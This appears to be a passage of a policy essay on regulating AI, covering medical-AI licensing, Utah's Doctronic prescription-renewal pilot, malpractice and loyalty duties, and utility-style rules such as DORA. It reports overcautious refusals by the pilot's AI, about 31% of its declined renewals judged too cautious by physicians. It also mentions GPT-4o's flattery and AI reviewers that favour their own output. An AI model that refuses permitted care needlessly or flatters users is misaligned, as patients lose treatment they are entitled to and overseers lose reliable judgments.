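According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, under the proposal a developer would get a licence for its base model. The licensing authority would set the model's scope of practice and minimum performance. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes "digital boards" that would receive complaints and could put a model on probation, require the developer to patch it, or revoke its licence. The boards would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Under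 a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for mistakes. As the system became more autonomous, liability would move to the developer.

An editorial in the same medical journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal a clever thought experiment but says it would probably be hard to decide who is responsible and to find regulators with the right expertise. Finding qualified regulators is a serious problem. Medical board members can judge a colleague's treatment because they have done the same job, but few of them could tell whether a patch had fixed a model.

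Licensing also has commercial supporters. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would create a new type of licensed health care provider for AI services and require malpractice cover. The institute points out that AI services cannot be reimbursed without a licence, so their makers must charge patients directly or sell to existing providers.

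### Holding developers to a professional standard

*AI Malpractice* (2024), by law professor Bryan Choi, focuses on the people who build AI rather than the system. Courts decide what care was reasonable in an ordinary negligence case, but in a malpractice case they mostly defer to the profession's customs. Choi thinks this deference suits work that society depends on, that always carries some risk, and where experts disagree about the right method.

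Choi argued that ordinary software development fits this description better than AI does, because society did not yet depend on AI and AI developers might come to agree on common methods. Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. As AI became part of ordinary life, courts could move to a malpractice standard where experts still disagreed, and to ordinary negligence where they agreed. Hundreds of millions of people now use chat assistants, so Choi's first reason for strict liability is weaker than it was in 2024.

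A standard based on custom has a weakness in a young field, because the custom may be poor. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. If its competitors had none either, a court that deferred to custom might have found nothing wrong.

### Duties of loyalty

A competent adviser can still be disloyal. Suppose an AI assistant recommends one of two equally good allergy drugs because the drug's manufacturer pays the assistant's developer. The patient is not harmed, so a malpractice claim would fail, but a doctor who took such a payment would have broken a duty to the patient.

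Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive information about people who depend on them should be *information fiduciaries*. A fiduciary must put another person's interests before its own. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. An assistant that carries advertising creates this conflict, though lawmakers could decide that the duty to users comes first.

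Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also imposes duties of loyalty. But under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of that law, a computer program is only an instrument of the person using it and cannot be an agent. In 2024 Ian Ayres and Balkin suggested that, because AI has no intentions, courts should judge its behaviour by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible.

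Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on agency law and economics. Like a human agent, an AI agent may know more than the person it acts for and has discretion over how to do the job. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

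Utah has tested part of the licensing idea. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. It is the first state-approved programme of its kind, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

In a contract signed in October 2025, Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, rather than give the system a licence. The contract allows one extension of up to a year (Utah Department of Commerce, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Patients can still sue. The state can cancel the contract at any time and for any reason, which is easier than revoking a doctor's licence.

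The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up her latest prescription and asks her about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and whether the drug still works. It can then renew any of about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

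The trial imitates medical training. Physicians review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and its decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. By November, these numbers applied separately to each group of medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

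The state's medical board learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical decision and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

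Bressman, who wants to license medical AI, also criticises Utah's approach, calling it "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). However, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals too cautious.

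Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but a renewal counted as correct if either of two doctors approved it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

Doctors also appear to disagree with one another often. In about 6% of the recommended renewals in the same figures, the first doctor wanted more information and the second thought the system had enough. A human doctor might therefore fail the test Utah has set for its next trial, in which a company called Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Its system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

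There is little evidence on safety. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if nobody was harmed in 600 renewals, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 200, by the 3/n rule for tests in which no failures are observed. For at least the first seven months, doctors checked each renewal in advance, so the record mostly reflects the AI and a doctor working together.

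After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick Doctronic's system.

Utah has expanded the programme anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state had approved three more trials by October. One lets Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned of this kind of "scope creep" (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

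### From a waiver to legislation

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises draft legislation that Utah officials published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. Under the draft, AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's. Checking a sample of decisions would not count as review, and neither would approval by a clinician with too little time to judge each case.

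The draft also combines licensing ideas with malpractice law. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system as if the system were a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone able to configure the system or switch it off, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. When a clinician makes the final decision and relies on a wrong AI output, the draft presumes that the clinician met the standard of care unless a reasonable clinician would have noticed the error.

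Jurors would have to decide what a reasonable clinician would have noticed, and AI affects their judgement. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share was 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

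Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs without human approval. The AI would need both state authorisation and FDA clearance, so the bill would regulate it as both a professional and a product. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Chatbots without a licence

Other states have tried to keep AI out of licensed professions. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest a health care licence. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. A developer can avoid California's ban on false titles by removing the word "doctor" from a chatbot that still gives the same advice. The Illinois law is harder to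 evade, but officials have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

Lawyers have argued for years about whether professional licensing rules apply to software. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let customers pursue a claim that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was practising law without a licence. The judge distinguished a kit that customers fill in themselves from a service that turns their answers into a finished document. LegalZoom settled the case after the ruling.

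DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A law firm sued it for unauthorised practice of law, but a judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown it had been harmed. The Federal Trade Commission had more success with ordinary consumer protection law, alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

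Bans on unlicensed practice protect clients from bad advice and professionals from competition, but they can also leave people with no help. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Patients in those areas may run out of medicine if an AI isn't allowed to renew their prescriptions.

### What an exam shows about a model

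An exam can predict how a doctor will perform partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can answer hard questions about heart disease can usually also read a chart, notice that a patient is confused and remember what a colleague said an hour ago, so examiners do not have to test those abilities separately.

An exam score predicts less about an AI model's work than about a doctor's, because AI abilities are much less even than those of human professionals. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, but chatbots of that period also invented court cases, a mistake few newly qualified lawyers would make. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same unevenness in Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, which handled some tasks competently and failed unpredictably at others.

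Doctronic's figures show a similar gap, though they come from different kinds of tests. In its application, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. For prescription renewals, which sound easier, physicians agreed with 91% of its approvals and 69% of its refusals.

Professionals also have to recognise cases beyond their competence and refer them to someone else. Claudius offered to deliver goods in person, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it could not recognise its own limits. Doctronic's system uses preset rules to refer difficult cases, which is safer than relying on the model to notice them.

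Regulators could test each task separately, as Utah does. But Utah's trial works because the state fixed the drugs, the questions and the permitted decisions in advance. Those limits are very close to an intended purpose, and product law can already handle a system that has one. A professional licence has the advantage of covering cases nobody listed, and Utah has not yet tested an AI on that basis.

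### Copies, updates and penalties

A doctor who does not know that two drugs interact endangers only their own patients. If 50 of a state's 5,000 doctors do not know about the interaction, the other 4,950 will still prescribe correctly. If one model renews every prescription and misses the interaction, it endangers every patient who takes both drugs. The developer can correct all the copies at once, which is much easier than finding and retraining 50 doctors, but someone has to discover the mistake first.

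Updates to an AI system make it unclear what the regulator has licensed. Doctors change too, but slowly. After seeing that some refusals were too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the earlier reviews would then cover a more cautious system than the one in use. Utah bases its review stages on the number of patients, not the version of the system. A regulator could require a new probation period after a significant change, though it would again have to decide which changes are significant.

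Doctors are influenced by the threat of losing their licence because they spent years earning it and need the income. A model has no career to protect, but revoking its licence can still stop it from treating patients if the developer controls all the copies. The prospect of losing revenue may also influence the developer. A licensing board might hesitate to revoke the licence of a model that serves a million patients, because they would all lose their provider on the same day.

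### How closely a regulator could watch

Supporters of licensing can reply that an AI's practice is easier to observe than a doctor's. Most consultations with doctors are private, and a medical board usually hears about them only if somebody complains, whereas Doctronic has promised to log every decision point. An inspector could also rerun an old case on the same system with the patient's age or sex changed. A doctor given the same test might remember the case or guess the test's purpose.

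This is a strong reply, and it could compensate for much of what an entry exam misses. But a log contains only what the patient told the system, so it may not reveal that she forgot to mention chest pain. Somebody also has to read it. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals a month, one in 1,000 of them is wrong, and physicians check a random 5%. Their chance of seeing at least one of the errors is

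1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every interaction. But language models tend to favour their own output, so an AI reviewer may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Human reviewers could check every renewal. At two minutes each, 10,000 renewals a month would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time doctors. Checking a general assistant that answered ten million medical questions a day would take more than 40,000 doctors at the same rate.

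## Regulating AI as infrastructure

Product law deals with dangerous answers from an AI system, but it has few rules for what happens when millions of people depend on one supplier and that supplier fails, raises its prices or turns customers away. If a general assistant answered ten million medical questions a day, for example, a one-day outage would leave all of them unanswered. Lawmakers have long handled such problems in railways, electricity and telephone networks by regulating those services as infrastructure.

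### Frischmann's three criteria

The law professor Brett Frischmann defined infrastructure in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005) by how people use it. A resource is infrastructure if many people can share it without using it up, most of the demand for it comes from productive activities that need it as an input, and those activities are of many different kinds. A road meets all three criteria, because one car normally leaves room for the next and people value the road mainly for the jobs, shops and friends it takes them to.

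A million people can use a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, without wearing them out. Running the model is different because each answer occupies some chips for a while. Frischmann calls resources like this partially nonrival, meaning that people can share them up to a limit and the capacity renews itself. A motorway works the same way, since an extra car slows other drivers at rush hour but not when the road is empty. The motorway's owner can add lanes, let everybody queue, or keep lorries off the road at busy times. A model provider with too many requests can likewise buy more computing power, slow down every answer, or restrict customers who run long agent tasks.

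A chip is an ordinary private good, because two companies cannot install the same one. Cloud companies make chips shareable by connecting thousands of them and renting out time on them. The resulting computing capacity is like a motorway, which many people can use but which has limited room, so a regulator might have to decide who gets capacity during a shortage. Model weights are closer to an idea, because one person's use leaves no less for others, and they are scarce only when their developer keeps them private.

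General-purpose models also meet the criterion about demand, since companies build legal research tools, tutoring programs and much else on them. Frischmann's definition allows for some people chatting with an assistant for its own sake, just as it allows for some people driving on roads for pleasure. The range of uses is the easiest criterion to satisfy. The same breadth that leaves a general-purpose model without a fixed intended purpose qualifies it as infrastructure, while a CV-ranking program would not qualify because it does only one job.

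For Frischmann, whether owners should have to open infrastructure to everyone depends on how customers use it. When customers use it to make ordinary commercial goods, competition between them usually shows what access is worth. The case for open access is stronger when customers produce benefits they cannot sell, such as basic research. An advertising agency may outbid a university for the same computing capacity even if the university's work on a neglected disease would be worth more to society.

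### What utility law would require of a model provider

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying the American law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI. It divides the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chips and cloud computing are the most concentrated, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud.

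Suppose a start-up in Madrid builds a legal research tool on a developer's model, and the developer then launches its own legal tool. A *structural separation* would keep the developer out of that business. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman see the most promise in separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so Google could not both rent out computers and sell its Gemini models. Separating models from applications would be even more disruptive, because OpenAI could no longer sell both ChatGPT and access to the model behind it. The rule is at least easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

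Under a *non-discrimination* rule, the developer could keep its legal tool but would have to give the start-up the same model versions, at the same speed and price, as its own team. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules for models and APIs as well as for the cloud. The rule has to cover prices, or the developer could charge the start-up too much for it to survive. Regulators would find this rule harder to police because someone has to notice small differences in treatment, such as answers that arrive half a second late, and the start-up may be afraid to complain about a supplier it cannot replace.

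Utilities usually also have a *duty to serve*, which Narechania and Sitaraman describe as being open to all comers, with limited exceptions. Under this duty, the developer could not reject the start-up for being a competitor. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found that developers use them to keep out competitors or particular industries, as well as to prevent harm. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues for equal access by comparing these models to electricity, on the grounds that anyone excluded from them may be at a great economic disadvantage. Product law doesn't help a small firm that is refused access to a model, because the model can still be perfectly safe.

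Utility law often controls entry and exit too. An American company needs federal approval to build or abandon an interstate gas pipeline. For a model provider, entry control would mean getting a licence before launch, and exit control would mean keeping an old model running until customers had switched. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. The start-up in Madrid tested its legal tool on one version of a model, and might need months to adapt if that version were withdrawn. But a duty to keep old models running could prolong the use of a flawed one, so regulators would need to make exceptions for safety.

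Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a common API, so that customers could switch models more easily, much as telephone customers can keep their number when they change company. This would only partly reduce lock-in, because two models may answer the same request differently, and the start-up would still have to repeat its tests after switching.

### Many customers, one failure

Suppose ten banks use AI to detect fraud, and any supplier has a 1% chance of an outage on a given day. On average, 0.1 banks a day lose the service, whether they use ten suppliers or share one. The chance that all ten lose it on the same day is very different:

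ten independent suppliers: 0.01^10 = 10^−20

one shared supplier: 0.01

A conformity assessment of one bank's system would produce the same result however many other banks used the same AI provider, even though the danger comes from that number. The European Central Bank published research on this dependence on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the ECB found the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

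Customers that use the same model can share its mistakes as well as its outages. If every large employer in a city ranked applicants with the same model, a person the model misjudged might get no interviews, even though each employer could show a low error rate.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which filters and directs traffic for a large share of the world's websites, left many people unable to open ChatGPT or Claude. A file that supplied data to Cloudflare's machine learning model for detecting bots had doubled in size by mistake, and when Cloudflare distributed it, the software that read it crashed. By Cloudflare's account, the errors began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked normally by 17:06. Neither chatbot's model was at fault, but anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

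### The suppliers that banks depend on

The first list of critical technology suppliers from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities did not include Cloudflare. The authorities published it on the day of the Cloudflare outage, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) points out.

The European Supervisory Authorities designated critical technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Each company keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities first collected these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions and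 how easily they could replace it. A supplier's stated purpose is not one of the criteria, so a general-purpose service is no harder to classify than a specialised one.

The authorities named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each has a lead overseer that can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. A company can decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the supervisory staff at about 30, which is few for overseeing companies of this size. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports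 that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

No specialist AI developer is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. Suppliers can apply voluntarily, according to PayTechLaw.

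Until then, DORA reaches OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly. A bank that buys from them must manage the risk as it would with any other technology supplier. Morgan Lewis suggests that the authorities could also look more closely at unlisted companies by examining how listed ones handle subcontractors. A bank may get some protection from this scrutiny if it uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys the same model directly from Anthropic.

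These dependencies already cause trouble. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Denis Beau of the Bank of France gave a higher figure at the Paris conference, saying that 60% of the serious incidents reported in France directly or indirectly involved outside suppliers (První zprávy, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*, 2026). Neither figure isolates AI. The European Central Bank advises financial companies to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions (Paperjam, *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*). Cloudflare's outage suggests that financial companies should also check what those providers have in common.

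### NIS2 and the rest of the economy

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity law, covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations, which must manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

The directive lists cloud services, data centres and search engines but not AI models, though it may still cover some AI providers. It defines cloud computing to include on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, which describes a model API fairly well. ChatGPT's search function could also count as a search engine, because the directive's definition is close to the one the Commission applied when it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. No authority appears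 to have confirmed either reading.

Under the Commission's detailed rules, an incident is significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Officials can apply this test to a general assistant without deciding what the assistant is for or which answers are correct. But under this test, bad medical advice from an assistant that stays online is not a significant incident.

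Infrastructure rules can also conflict with withdrawal, product law's strongest sanction. If the AI Office ordered a provider to withdraw a dangerous model at once, every bank and hospital that relied on it would lose it the same day. Product and infrastructure regulators would have to plan such a withdrawal together, with replacements ready.

### Competition, change and downloadable models

Utility rules suit markets that change slowly, but AI models change every few months. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the basic structure of the supply chain is stable even when the products are not. This is convincing for chips and the cloud but less so for models. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek met or exceeded its American rivals' performance with a fraction of their resources. A regulator that had set American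 developers' prices a few months earlier might have had to set them again.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market with several providers and nearly uniform low prices, and compares it to the electricity grid. If that is right, there is little reason to regulate the price of models. There is still a case for supervising reliability, because rival providers can depend on the same cloud company or on Cloudflare.

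Downloadable models weaken the case further. A bank that runs one on its own computers does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it, raise its price or suffer an outage. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the model still needs chips and often cloud computing from the same few companies. They add that openness can strengthen a dominant company, as it did with Google's Android, which is open source but has only one serious rival on mobile phones. Banks that download the same model can also still fail together, because all the copies have the same flaws.

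Regulation can also protect the companies it was meant to control. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that it may create barriers to entry, as happened in American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airline to the national network between 1938 and 1978. AI companies may want DORA supervision partly because it would reassure banks and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Licensing entry therefore looks like the least suitable part of utility law for AI models. Duties that begin only once many customers depend on a supplier, as under DORA, are less likely to keep newcomers out.

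### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

A provider with a duty to serve everyone could not easily refuse customers who want help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Utility law has dealt with milder versions of this conflict, for example by letting railways refuse to carry dangerous goods. Lawmakers could let a model provider reject dangerous uses on published grounds if it applied the same rules to competitors and its own products. That would improve on current practice. Klyman found that developers alone decide which uses are acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce their rules.

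AI is only partly comparable to older utilities. A telephone company can carry a call without listening to it, but a model provider may have to read requests and check who sent them to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. A general duty to serve should not cover the most dangerous models, because the safeguard for those models is limiting access to vetted customers.

A duty to serve would also change how the AI Act works, because a provider that had to serve every lawful customer could no longer avoid the high-risk requirements by excluding recruitment and the other listed uses. Two equally capable assistants would then have the same duties, regardless of their terms of use. But each provider would have to test its assistant for every listed use, including those no customer wanted. Hacker and colleagues rejected the Council's plan for general-purpose systems in 2023 because of this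 burden.
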